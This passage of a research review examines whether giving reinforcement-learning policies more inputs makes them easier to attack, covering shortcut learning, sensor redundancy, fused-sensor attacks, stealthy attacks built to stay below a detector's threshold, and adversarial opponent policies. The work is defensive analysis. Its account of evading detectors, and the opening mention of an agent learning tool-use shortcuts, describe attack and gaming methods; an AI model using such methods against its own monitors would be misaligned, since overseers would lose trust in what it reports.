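Tags that suggested code had little effect on the agent's use of Python. During training the agent had improved at the factual questions but hardly at the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues conclude that it learned shortcuts only for the tool it had learned to use well. This resembles the trade-off that Gleave and colleagues proposed, since the agent acquired the weakness along with the skill. But Yang and colleagues were able to prevent the weakness by penalising every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary, which reduced the search rate on those mathematics problems to 0.2 per cent with or without the tag.

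### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Some policies learn by copying an expert's recorded actions instead of by collecting reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose camera can see the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy can predict the driver's braking almost perfectly from the light, so it may never learn to brake for pedestrians. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn what makes the driver brake.

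De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in five tasks. The resulting policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but when they controlled the task, they either needed many more demonstrations or failed. In the two tasks without images, the comparison policy received random noise in place of the previous action, so both policies had the same number of input dimensions. The policy that received the previous action performed worse.

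Wang and colleagues trained driving policies in a realistic video game, with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| Input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The difference in distance is more convincing than the difference in collisions, because the collision counts vary widely, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) argues that this failure is common when a policy sees past observations, because the policy can work out its previous action from them and repeat it.

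The problem persists in current robotics. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. Horizontal pulls had mostly appeared against a white background in the demonstrations, so the robot often pulled horizontally when it saw one, even if another book lay on top, and that book fell. An attacker could trigger this error by hanging up a white sheet as the background. The robot succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and rebalancing the demonstrations raised this to 84 per cent without changing the cameras.

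*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reliance on incidental visual details in robot models that follow spoken or written instructions. Models trained with the paper's method averaged 69.1 per cent success under visual changes, 11.4 points above the best alternative.

An input can mislead a policy when the training target is calculated from it. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a small network to correct a large robot model, using moments when a human operator takes over. The network's target is the operator's action minus the model's action. They prove that if the network also receives the model's action as an input, its task is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch, because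 it can predict that action and subtract the model's. More data would not remove this shortcut, so they leave the input out.

Causal confusion of this kind is mainly a problem for imitation learning, because a policy that learns from reward experiences the consequences of waiting for the brake light before braking. De Haan and colleagues also used feedback from the environment in their remedy. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, tried out different subsets in the environment, and kept the inputs that led to high reward. In the two tasks without images, tens of episodes were enough to recover most of the lost performance.

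### Thin coverage of a larger input space

Each new input multiplies the number of possible observations, while the amount of training usually stays the same. If each of the 32 message numbers in Breakout could take only two values, there would be about 4.3 billion possible messages for every state. With a fixed f, the victim sees only one of them per state during training. Its response to the rest depends on how its network generalises, and an attacker can search through them after training.

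Irrelevant inputs that vary at random cause a different problem, because the agent almost never sees the same observation twice. In *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Grooten, Sokar and colleagues (2023) added pure-noise inputs to a simulated humanoid's 376 original inputs until noise made up 90 per cent of the observation. SAC, a standard learning algorithm, failed to learn a decent policy in a million steps. They then removed 80 per cent of the connections from the network's input layer and, during training, repeatedly replaced the weakest remaining ones with new random connections. This version performed about as well with the noise as ordinary SAC did without it.

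Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, used harder distractors, some of which imitated real state variables or drifted during the episode. The table compares SAC's average return on the full observation, at three difficulty levels with up to 100 distractors, with its return on the relevant inputs alone.

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard | Relevant inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
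| Walker | 857 | 902 | 414 | 785 |
| Cheetah | 508 | 113 | 63 | 472 |
| Reacher (hard version) | 748 | 12 | 8 | 925 |

The distractors ruined learning in two tasks at medium difficulty but did no harm in the third. Liu and colleagues could usually identify the relevant inputs by making the robot act at random and checking which inputs changed in response. In 11 of 12 settings, a policy trained on the inputs selected this way matched one trained on the correct set.

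Both studies measured performance without an attacker, and observing more still made the policies worse. The first half of the proposed trade-off, that observing more improves ordinary performance, can therefore fail too. A network that still reacts to random noise after training should also react to noise that an attacker chooses, but measuring the size of that effect would need a separate test.

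### Tables are no way out

Every policy for a task of realistic size is a function approximator, so the guarantee in Proposition 1 covers tabular learners that few people can use. A table for Breakout would need about 10¹²⁰ rows even if each of the 400 state numbers took only two values. If an irrelevant input takes one of 100 values at random, a table also has to learn the task 100 times over, whereas a network can learn to give that input no weight. A network's shared weights allow messages to interfere, but they also allow the network to act sensibly in states it has never met.

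Proposition 2 offers little more protection. Neural networks trained with PPO are not guaranteed in general to reach an optimal policy, and training always stops at some point. A victim that would eventually have learned to ignore the messages still has a bad policy if its designers deploy it before then.

The propositions imply that extra inputs that leave the task unchanged can do harm only through the way a learner generalises from one observation to another. Designers can influence this generalisation without removing any inputs, by using smaller starting weights, sparser input layers, rebalanced demonstrations or a penalty for unnecessary tool calls. But the experiments on these remedies used fixed tags, backgrounds and noise, whereas an attacker would look for an input that the remedy had missed. A larger observation can therefore make a particular trained network easier to manipulate,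 even if a better-trained network with the same observation would be safe.

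## The case that more observations protect a policy

Lu and colleagues' attacker used inputs that were irrelevant to the task. Designers usually add a sensor because it is relevant, and often because it overlaps with an existing one. When sensors overlap, an attacker has to falsify several readings at once and keep them consistent, so on this view a larger observation space makes a policy harder to manipulate.

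Suppose three sensors measure the distance to an opponent, and an attacker controls the third. They report 2.0, 2.1 and 50 metres. The average is about 18 metres, and the attacker can shift it by any amount. The median, or middle reading, is 2.1 metres, and it stays between 2.0 and 2.1 whatever the third sensor reports.

The same rule works for 2s + 1 sensors of which an attacker corrupts s. Counting the median itself, at least s + 1 readings lie at or below it, and at most s of them are corrupted, so at least one uncorrupted reading is no higher than the median. By the same count, at least one is no lower, so the median always lies within the range of the uncorrupted readings. With only 2s sensors, the s corrupted ones could all report 5 metres while the others report 2, and no rule could determine which group was corrupted. Detecting an attack takes only s + 1 sensors, because at least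 one is uncorrupted and any false reading that matters will differ from its reading.

A policy that reads one sensor has no defense against an attacker who controls that sensor. Taking the median of three sensors triples the length of the observation and protects the policy if the attacker controls only one of them. Adding inputs that the attacker cannot reach also reduces the share of the observation the attacker controls, which helps even without a median, as in the linear example.

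### Recovering a state from corrupted sensors

Most sensors on a robot measure different things, so it cannot simply take their median. But physics links the quantities they measure, and control theorists have worked out when such sensors can correct each other. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a state x that follows a known linear rule, with p sensors reading it:

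x(t+1) = Ax(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

The vector e(t) is the attacker's contribution. It is zero for honest sensors and can be any number for corrupted ones. They proved that T steps of readings determine the state, whichever q sensors the attacker corrupts, exactly when

for every z ≠ 0, more than 2q sensors respond to z within T steps.

Here z is the difference between two possible starting states, and a sensor responds to z if its readings would differ between them. Suppose only 2q sensors respond to z. The attacker can make q of them report what they would if the other state were the true one. Half of those 2q sensors then fit one state and half fit the other, while the remaining sensors fit both, so the readings cannot show which state is the true one.

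A system is observable if its sensor readings over time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, report that the state can be recovered despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable no matter which 2s sensors are removed. Therefore, no method can always recover the state once an attacker controls half the sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems can tolerate any number of corrupted sensors below half.

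Some ordinary designs are exceptions. The state of a cart moving at constant speed consists of its position and velocity. Three position sensors tolerate one corrupted sensor, because successive positions also reveal the velocity. Two position sensors and three velocity sensors tolerate none, because if the two position sensors disagree by a constant amount, the velocity readings are consistent with either of them. The five-sensor design has a longer observation but weaker protection, because protection depends on how many sensors provide information about each part of the state.

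These theorems assume that the designer knows A and C, that the attacked sensors stay the same over time, and that the sensors are otherwise exact. Noise would let an attacker hide small falsifications within the normal error. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the condition to a class of nonlinear systems. The best decoder looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that would explain the readings, but this problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Fawzi and colleagues also give a fast decoder, which minimises the total discrepancy between readings and prediction, but it needs a stronger condition: for every z, the total response of any q sensors must be smaller than that of all the others.

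They also show that a controller can stabilise the system despite corrupted sensors only if the state can be recovered. A designer can therefore put a resilient estimator in front of an ordinary controller and lose nothing in principle. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no such estimator unless someone builds one or training produces one.

### Fused sensors with one source under attack

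Driving systems often combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Engineers commonly expect this sensor fusion to protect against attacks, since one source can expose errors in another. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) tested this expectation on networks with three sources. In the driving task, the networks had to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and one computed from a stereo camera. The attacker could change each value in one source by at most a sixteenth of its range, and the other two stayed intact. The table gives average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100.

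| Network | No attack | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins features from all three sources | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Averages three single-source networks | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Trained to find the inconsistent source | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Uses only the two intact sources | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The last row shows that the intact sources held almost all the information the task required. The standard networks failed because they did not use it. Averaging failed because one extreme output shifts the mean, as in the example with three distance readings. For this task, a standard network with three sources did not do significantly better under attack than one that used only the attacked source. An attacker did not need to know how the network combined its sources.

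Yang and colleagues' defence adds a network that compares the features from all three sources and estimates the probability that each source is inconsistent with the others. The system then gives most weight to a combination that leaves out the suspect source. They trained only this network and the fusion layers, about 3 per cent of the parameters in the driving task, and tested the system against attacks computed with full knowledge of the defence. It came within about 5 points of the networks that used only the intact sources. When there was no attack, the defence lowered performance by 3 points.

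The remedy worked less well where the sources shared less information. In a second task, networks had to recognise kitchen activities from video frames, motion and sound. The extra network identified the attacked source in 73 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 93 to 98 per cent in the driving task. It also wrongly flagged about a third of unaltered kitchen inputs as attacked. Sound and motion can each add information about an activity without showing whether the video has been altered.

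Two sources cannot form a majority when they disagree, so the result depends on which one the network relies on more. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six networks that combine cameras with LiDAR, changing only the camera images. Cameras contribute less than LiDAR to this task, but they are much cheaper to attack because a printed patch is enough. Patches attached to a target object reduced its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. Two of the networks were also sensitive to the background, and a patch on the road or a wall cut their mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353, although the LiDAR data still showed the surrounding objects. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a fused network is only as secure as its most vulnerable source. If so, adding a camera to a LiDAR system can improve its ordinary accuracy but also give an attacker another way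 to manipulate it, the trade-off that Gleave and colleagues proposed. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this trade-off holds under standard training, and that better training can largely prevent it when there are three overlapping sources.

These networks detect objects and do not choose actions. *STA* (2026) studies driving policies trained by reinforcement learning, using an attack that replaces the current features from one source with older ones. To a first approximation, the change in the policy's action is

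‖J_m (z_m(t − k) − z_m(t))‖,

where z_m(t) stands for the features from source m at time t, k is the delay, and J_m measures how strongly the policy responds to them. The attack therefore does most harm through a source that changes quickly and that the policy relies on. A new source adds little risk of this kind if the policy hardly responds to it, though in that case it probably adds little to ordinary performance either.

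### Backups against failure and against attack

The evidence that redundancy helps is clearer for accidental failures than for attacks. In *Optimizing Sensor Redundancy in Sequential Decision-Making Problems*, Nüßlein, Zorn and colleagues (2025) studied which of a trained policy's sensors to back up when the budget cannot cover them all. In their model, sensor i fails at the start of an episode with probability dᵢ and then reads zero until the end. A backup lowers this probability to dᵢ², because both copies must fail. They estimated the policy's return with each sensor and each pair of sensors missing, then searched for the set of backups with the highest expected return within the budget.

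On the simulated hopping robot, the average return was 1,979 with no backup sensors, 2,674 with the chosen backups and 3,221 with every backup. On the two-legged walker, the figures were 2,402, 3,388 and 4,097. In the four tasks small enough to check every combination of backups, the method found the best combination. A backup takes the failed sensor's place in the observation, so it protects the policy without lengthening the input.

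The system can detect a dead sensor and switch to the backup, but a sensor corrupted by an attacker can keep sending plausible values. If two copies disagree, the system cannot tell which is right, so tolerating one corrupted sensor takes three copies, while tolerating one dead sensor takes two. If each sensor goes wrong independently in 10 per cent of episodes, both of two copies go wrong in 1 per cent, and at least two of three in 2.8 per cent. But an attacker who can corrupt one sensor can probably corrupt identical ones the same way, and then the probability that all of them are corrupted stays close to 10 per cent however many copies there are.

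The best place for a backup also changes when the threat is an attacker rather than an accident. Nüßlein and colleagues weight each loss by its probability, whereas an attacker would look for the unprotected sensor whose loss does the most damage. Backups that are optimal against accidents could leave that sensor exposed.

### Memory as a larger observation

Filan and Gleave noted that memory in effect adds past observations to a policy's input. An attacker who perturbs every observation controls much more of what a policy with memory uses. Memory is therefore a good test of whether more attacker-controlled input always makes a policy more vulnerable.

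*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which past observations protect a policy. An agent in a small grid must reach a target and avoid traps, while an attacker can make its position appear to be a neighbouring square. Under attack, the best memoryless policy for the unattacked grid repeatedly walked into a trap. That policy was stored as a table with no neural network, so even a perfectly trained memoryless policy can fail. A policy that used past observations and actions, with only eight internal memory states, earned almost the full reward. However, Zhang and colleagues computed it for that particular attacker, so it might do worse against a new one.

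They then compared memoryless networks with recurrent ones on four simulated robots. During training, the recurrent networks could learn from up to 100 past steps. For the ant, which has 111 numbers per observation, that means up to 11,100 perturbed numbers. They trained some policies normally and others by alternating between training the policy and training an attacker against it. The table gives the average return under the most damaging of six kinds of attack. Each figure is for the policy with median robustness among 21 that they trained.

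| Robot | No memory, normal training | Memory, normal training | No memory, trained with attacker | Memory, trained with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 784 | 976 | 1,224 |
| Walker | 1,086 | 1,259 | 2,213 | 3,219 |
| Ant | −872 | −513 | 33 | 716 |
| Cheetah | −660 | −886 | 2,170 | 2,485 |

After normal training, memory made little difference, and policies with and without it failed badly under attack. When the policies trained with an attacker, those with memory did better under attack on all four robots. The walker's gain was smaller than the variation between episodes, and the cheetah's was much smaller, so the improvement across all four robots is more persuasive than any single gain. The policies with memory also earned between 349 and 928 more reward when nobody attacked them. In these tests, a larger observation improved both ordinary performance and robustness, even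 though the attacker could perturb all of it.

Memory was not always the most important factor. On the ant, a memoryless policy trained to respond smoothly to small input changes earned 2,511 under attack, while a policy with memory trained against an attacker earned only 716. Combining all three methods gave the best result on every robot, including 3,765 on the ant. Zhang and colleagues did not report the same combination without memory, so how much memory contributed is unknown. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) presents a later defence that also treats the true state as hidden under attack, using policies that form beliefs about that state instead of assuming each observation is accurate.

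### Detecting false observations

Past observations can also reveal an attack, because physical systems do not change at random. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) leaves the policy unchanged and adds two recurrent networks. One learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations and flags an observation when any value in its output differs too much from the corresponding input. The other then replaces the flagged observation with an estimate of the true one. Against four known kinds of attack, this defense did about as well as the best adversarial training of the time, and it did not reduce performance when there was no attack.

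Detection matters most when an attacker can make large changes. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, tested two methods of making policies robust. Randomised smoothing improved results under attack by an average of 61 per cent at a perturbation budget of 0.05 but only 15 per cent at 0.2. Training with an attacker improved them by 10 and 8 per cent at the same two budgets. At the larger budget, an automatic detector caught conventional attacks almost every time.

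An attacker who expects a detector can plan around it. Let ρ be the probability distribution of everything the victim observes and does without an attack, and ρ_ν the distribution under attack ν. Franzmeyer and colleagues' attacker minimises the victim's return subject to

KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Here ε limits how detectable the attack is, not the size of the perturbation. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no test based on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing. Such an attack is called perfectly illusory.

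Their smallest example has two starting states, A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The victim observes the state and picks an action. An attacker that always swaps the states reduces the expected return from 1 to 0, but the victim then observes A two-thirds of the time, which makes the attack detectable. A perfectly illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, and shows A half the time when the state is B, so the victim still observes A a third of the time. The observation is right only a third of the time, and the expected return is 1/6. The victim would pick the right action twice as often if it ignored the observation and always assumed B, but it can't tell from its observations that it is under attack.

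For longer tasks, the attacker can invent a false starting state and then show the victim how that state would have developed under the victim's own actions. In tests on four control tasks, the detector rarely caught attacks that Franzmeyer and colleagues had trained to stay close to the normal distribution. Ten human volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks could not reliably tell these attacks from normal behaviour either, although a study of ten people could easily miss a moderate difference. Conventional attacks did more harm when no detector was used, and the stealthy ones scored higher only when the attacker got no credit for episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. A detector can therefore limit the damage even when it catches nothing, because the attacker has to use less harmful attacks to avoid detection.

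An extra sensor that the attacker cannot alter makes deception much harder. Suppose the victim in the two-state example has a second sensor that identifies the state correctly 80 per cent of the time. The two sensors agree in 80 per cent of episodes without an attack, but in only 40 per cent under the attack described above. If the attacker cannot read the second sensor, any swapping lowers the rate of agreement, so no perfectly illusory attack remains. If the attacker can read it before choosing what to show, it can swap observations in a way that preserves the normal pattern, but the main observation is then correct at least 60 per cent of the time instead of 33 per cent. If the second sensor were always correct, any false observation would be detectable.

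Such a check may still come too late. Even the sensors that haven't been tampered with disagree in one episode out of five, so a single disagreement is weak evidence of an attack. The victim would need several episodes to be confident that something was wrong, and a car could crash in the first. More accurate sensors shorten the delay, as do long episodes with many readings to compare.

### When one attack reaches every channel

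The protection therefore works only if the attacker can reach just some of the channels, controlling one does not give control of the others, and the policy has learned to compare them. Separate sensors are less independent than they look if they all point at the same scene. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes an attack by Li and colleagues in which one specially shaped object deceived camera, LiDAR and radar together. Yang and colleagues' driving task has a similar weakness outside the laboratory. Its stereo depth map comes from camera images, so an object that misleads cameras could corrupt two of the three sources, which would then outvote the third.

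Adversarial policies are even harder to guard against with redundant sensors, because they do not falsify anything. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker makes the runner fail by actually lying on the ground with its limbs twisted. Adding a second camera or taking the median of many sensors would only confirm that pose and show it to the runner more accurately. A detector might flag the pose as unusual, since it produced rare activations in the runner's network, but the runner would also need a safe way to respond.

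## Does observation size predict vulnerability in experiments?

If observation size matters by itself, lengthening a policy's observation without changing the rest of the task should make the policy easier to attack. Czempin and Gleave have come closest to testing this, by adding a channel of one-hot tokens to the two-player game Simple Push.

### Adding a channel to Simple Push

In Simple Push, an aggressor and a defender move on a plane with two landmarks, a target and a decoy. Only the defender knows which is which. The aggressor earns more when it is close to the target and the defender is far away, and the defender's reward is the negative of the aggressor's. The aggressor therefore has to work out which landmark is the target by watching the defender.

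Czempin and Gleave trained both players by self-play for 25 million steps. They then froze one player and used Gleave and colleagues' method to train an attacker in place of the other. An attack succeeded if the attacker earned more than the self-play opponent it replaced. Without the channel, no attack succeeded. This fits Gleave's expectation that the attack would be hard in such simple games.

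They then let each player send the other one token per time step, and tried channels with 10, 25, 50 and 100 tokens. Attacks succeeded with 50 or more tokens and failed with fewer than 25, but the paper leaves the result at exactly 25 unclear. The tokens are cheap talk, so an optimal player would ignore them. Czempin and Gleave take the result as support for the hypothesis that more dimensions make adversarial policies easier to find.

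But an accumulation of many small changes can't explain this result. With the one-hot code, switching tokens changes exactly two numbers in the observation, however many tokens the channel has. Adding tokens only gives the attacker more to choose from. If each token shifts the victim's output by a random amount drawn from the same normal distribution, the largest available shift grows fairly gradually, averaging about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 tokens, 2.2 with 50 and 2.5 with 100. Encoding the same 50 tokens as six binary digits would show whether the number of messages or the number of dimensions matters, but Czempin and Gleave used only the one-hot code.

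Poorer training may explain part of the effect. Larger channels made training slower and less stable, so the victims with 50 or 100 tokens may have been worse players. Unstable training could also have weakened the self-play opponents, whose returns the attackers had to beat. But the victims trained for 25 million steps, 40 times as many as in earlier work on this game, so they probably did not lack training time. Czempin and Gleave describe the comparison between channel sizes only briefly and do not report the returns for each size, so it is hard to judge how much the training mattered.

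Vulnerability also differed greatly between the two roles, although both players received a 50-token channel. After 25 million steps, attackers playing the defender earned almost twice as much as the self-play defender. Attackers playing the aggressor needed about 20 million steps just to match the self-play aggressor, and were only slightly ahead after 50 million. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the defender is harder to fool because it already knows the target, while the aggressor has to learn it from an opponent who can mislead it. If so, the player with more information was more robust because the attacker could not alter that information.

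Finally, they kept the 50-token channel and changed the training. In population-based reinforcement learning, the victim trains against several opponents that start from different random weights. Training an aggressor against just two opponents tripled the total amount of training and removed most of its vulnerability. Attackers that trained for 25 million steps did about as well against it as ordinary opponents did, and those that trained for 50 million had only a small lead. Using 4, 8 or 16 opponents did not clearly help further. The extra observations had therefore made an attack possible only when the victim's training was also narrow.

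### Attacks through a few numbers

Laser Tag, the other game in the same study, needed no added channel. Two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Each sees 17 spaces ahead, 10 to the sides and 2 behind. Czempin and Gleave's attackers beat the self-play victims on average, but the results varied widely, and some victims were robust even though all of them had the same observation space and differed only in their random seeds. The attackers' average return also fell after about 20 million steps, so unstable attackers may explain some of the variation.

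Czempin and Gleave call Laser Tag low-dimensional. It is much smaller than the humanoid games if one counts the attacker's independent choices, because the opponent can only choose which space to stand in. But it would be larger if one counts the input numbers. If the view extends 10 spaces to each side, it covers 420 spaces, compared with the 24 joint positions of a humanoid opponent.

Training against more opponents helped here too, but less efficiently. With a population of 80, attackers needed almost twice as many steps to get ahead of the victim, but those that kept training eventually did. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents a victim needs depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows. They point out that the number of strategies is only loosely related to dimension, since some very simple games are strategically complex and some video games with large observations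 have only a few sensible strategies.

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found an attack that works through even fewer numbers. Their robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human walks on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The robot observes the whole state as 12 numbers: the coordinates of the robot, the human, the two boxes and the cart, and how many boxes each agent is holding. The human can influence the robot only through what the robot observes, mainly the human's own two coordinates, which have no bearing on the task, as in a cheap-talk channel.

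They trained five robots alongside a human that moved at random, and all five earned close to the maximum return. They then trained three attackers against each robot. The worst attack reduced a robot's average return by 126 per cent, making it negative, because the robot received a small penalty at every time step and delivered too little to offset it. The human typically loitered near the edge of the map and the robot froze. Attackers trained against one robot could also harm another, sometimes more than the attackers trained against the second robot did.

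Two coordinates were too few for a successful attack in Simple Push but enough in Lim and Soh's task. The attack probably worked in Lim and Soh's task because the randomly moving human had rarely strayed far in training, so the robots had seldom seen it near the edge. Lim and Soh trained new robots alongside a human that kept walking in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning, which took it over much more of the map. The attacks then had almost no effect, even though the observation still had the same 12 numbers. Across every pairing of robot and attacker, the lowest average return was 5.27 out of a possible 6, and most were above 5.5.

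The new robots' networks still gave weight to the human's position, so the robots had not learned to ignore the human. Lim and Soh hypothesize that the robots had instead learned to respond correctly wherever the human stood.

This remedy also suggests how size could matter indirectly. If each coordinate is divided into 10 intervals, two coordinates give 100 combinations, and a wandering human can visit all of them during training. Twenty-four joint positions would give 10²⁴ combinations, and training could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Lim and Soh make a similar point about more complex settings. A policy may then be more vulnerable when an attacker controls more of its observation, because training leaves more gaps. But Simple Push shows that a policy may not need to see every possibility in training, since two opponents can hardly have produced every possible sequence of 50 tokens.

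### Wins and draws in Sumo Ants

Gleave and colleagues' attack failed in Sumo Ants, where the attacker controls 15 numbers instead of 24. They took this as support for their hypothesis about dimension, but later attacks seem to overturn the result. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker that avoided losing in about 88 per cent of games against an ant. Bui and colleagues trained attackers using a second network that learned to predict the victim's next action, and these attackers avoided losing in about 80 per cent.

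Both figures add draws to wins. Bui and colleagues report wins in white cells and wins plus draws in grey cells. The difference between the two is the draw rate, and the remaining games are losses. The table shows percentages of 1,000 games, all from their tests.

| Opponent | Ants: attacker wins | Ants: draws | Ants: victim wins | Humanoids: attacker wins | Humanoids: draws | Humanoids: victim wins |
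|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 39 | 17 | 44 | 7 | 0 | 93 |
| Original attack (2019) | 10 | 31 | 59 | 22 | 39 | 39 |
| Reward-difference attack (2021) | 2 | 79 | 19 | 36 | 41 | 23 |
| Imitation-based attack (stronger version) | 3 | 77 | 20 | 72 | 15 | 13 |

Ants and humanoids look about equally vulnerable to the imitation-based attack if draws count as successes for the attacker (80 and 87 per cent), but not if only wins count (3 and 72 per cent). If a draw is worth half a win, both later attacks on ants score 41.5 points per 100 games, compared with 47.5 for a normal opponent. They outscore a normal opponent only if a draw is worth at least 0.6 of a win. The humanoid attack outscores a normal opponent on all of these measures.

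The attackers' rewards help explain the draws. Guo and colleagues trained their attacker to maximise the difference between its own reward and the victim's. When both players receive the same penalty for a draw, the difference is zero, which is better for the attacker than losing. Gleave and colleagues' reward gave their attacker no such incentive to draw, since it was negative for a draw as well as for a loss.

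Guo and colleagues' attacker jumps to the ground before touching its opponent, which counts as a draw under the original rules but a loss under Gleave and colleagues' version. Guo and colleagues' results are therefore not directly comparable with Gleave and colleagues' results.

An attacker who only wants to stop the victim from winning succeeds by forcing a draw, but a forced draw is little evidence about the effect of observation size unless it comes from misleading the victim. Guo and colleagues tested this by replacing the victim's view of its opponent with zeros. The victim's rate of wins plus draws barely changed, from 86 to 87 per cent, and they concluded that the attacker was exploiting the rules rather than the victim's observations. But because this rate counts draws as successes for the victim, it would have stayed the same even if blinding had turned many draws into victim wins.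 The test shows only that the attacker's few wins did not depend on what the victim saw.

Their conclusion is probably right anyway, because a player that jumps off at once ends the game whatever its opponent observes. Results from Bui and colleagues also support it. After they retrained victims against their stronger attack, the victim's win rate against that attack rose from 33 to 88 per cent in You Shall Not Pass but stayed at 20 per cent in Sumo Ants. If the draws had come from a weakness in the ant's policy, retraining should have removed at least some of them.

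The original contrast between ants and humanoids therefore holds, in that no attack in these studies often beats an ant. Its cause is still unclear. Guo and colleagues repeat the explanation that the attacker controls too few of the ant's observations, but they did not test it. The humanoid results are also a reason to interpret failed attacks cautiously. The attacker won 22 per cent of the time with the original attack and 72 per cent with the imitation-based one, though it controlled the same 24 numbers in both. Someone who had tried only the first attack would have thought the humanoid much safer than it was, and the same could be true of the ant.

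### Attacking part of an ant's observation

*Understanding Adversarial Vulnerabilities and Emergent Patterns in Multimodal RL*, a 2025 UniReps blog post, keeps the agent and its observation space fixed and varies how much of the observation an attacker can perturb. The agent, an ant, learned to walk through a simple maze using SAC. The attacker then perturbed the angles, the velocities, or the whole observation, changing each number by 0.005 in a direction meant to lower the network's estimate of future reward.

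Attacking the whole observation did the most damage, and attacking the angles did more than attacking the velocities. UniReps attributes these differences to the share of the observation under attack, which is "roughly one quarter" for velocities and larger for angles.

The post's own list of observations doesn't support this. It contains 27 numbers:

- 1 height;
- 12 angles, 4 for the orientation of the body and 8 for the joints;
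- 14 velocities, 6 for the body and 8 for the joints.

Velocities thus make up 52 per cent of the observation and angles 44 per cent. By this count, the attack on angles, the smaller group, did more damage, which is the opposite of what UniReps concludes.

A labelling mistake may explain this. The list gives the unit of the eight joint velocities as radians, as if they were angles. If the code grouped them with the angles, the "velocity" attack would have covered only 6 numbers (22 per cent) and the "angle" attack 20 numbers. The conclusion about shares would then fit the results, but the two attacks would be mislabelled.

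Even with the right labels, the comparison would not isolate the number of inputs, because the attacker used the same 0.005 for radians, metres per second and radians per second. A leg joint has a limited range of angles but can move quickly, so 0.005 is usually a larger fraction of an angle's normal range than of a joint velocity's. The attack on the angles might have done more damage for this reason alone. The policy may also rely more on angles, as UniReps suggests may happen in other systems. The post shows rewards only as plots, so one can't tell how large the difference was.

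If the damage does grow with the share of inputs attacked, this would agree with what Godfrey and colleagues found for image classifiers. It would not show that larger observations are more dangerous, because adding inputs the attacker cannot reach would lower the share.

Changing more numbers also made the attack easier to detect. With changes of 0.015, a neural network told attacked observations from normal ones with 98.9 per cent accuracy when the attacker changed both velocities and angles, 87.7 per cent when it changed only velocities and 82.1 per cent when it changed only angles. An attacker who controls more of the observation may therefore have to leave some of it unchanged to avoid detection.

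### Comparing standard robots

Researchers test perturbation attacks on the same few simulated robots, whose observations range from a handful of numbers to several hundred, so the published results can be sorted by observation size. Zhang and colleagues attacked three of these robots, using policies trained with plain PPO and policies trained with an added penalty for changing their actions when the observation changes slightly. The table shows the average return without an attack, the average return under the strongest of five attacks, and the share of the return that the policy kept.

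| Robot | Numbers in observation | Budget (ε) | Plain PPO | Share kept | With penalty | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,168 → 734 | 23% | 3,523 → 1,403 | 40% |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,620 → 914 | 20% | 4,912 → 2,468 | 50% |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 5,271 → 884 | 17% | 6,624 → 6,074 | 92% |

With plain PPO, the share kept falls as the observation grows, as the hypothesis predicts, but only slightly. The hopper and the humanoid have the same budget, and in the linear example the largest possible shift in an output would be nearly six times as big for the humanoid. But the experiment might have missed even a large difference, because both policies had almost collapsed at this budget. A smaller budget would have given a better comparison.

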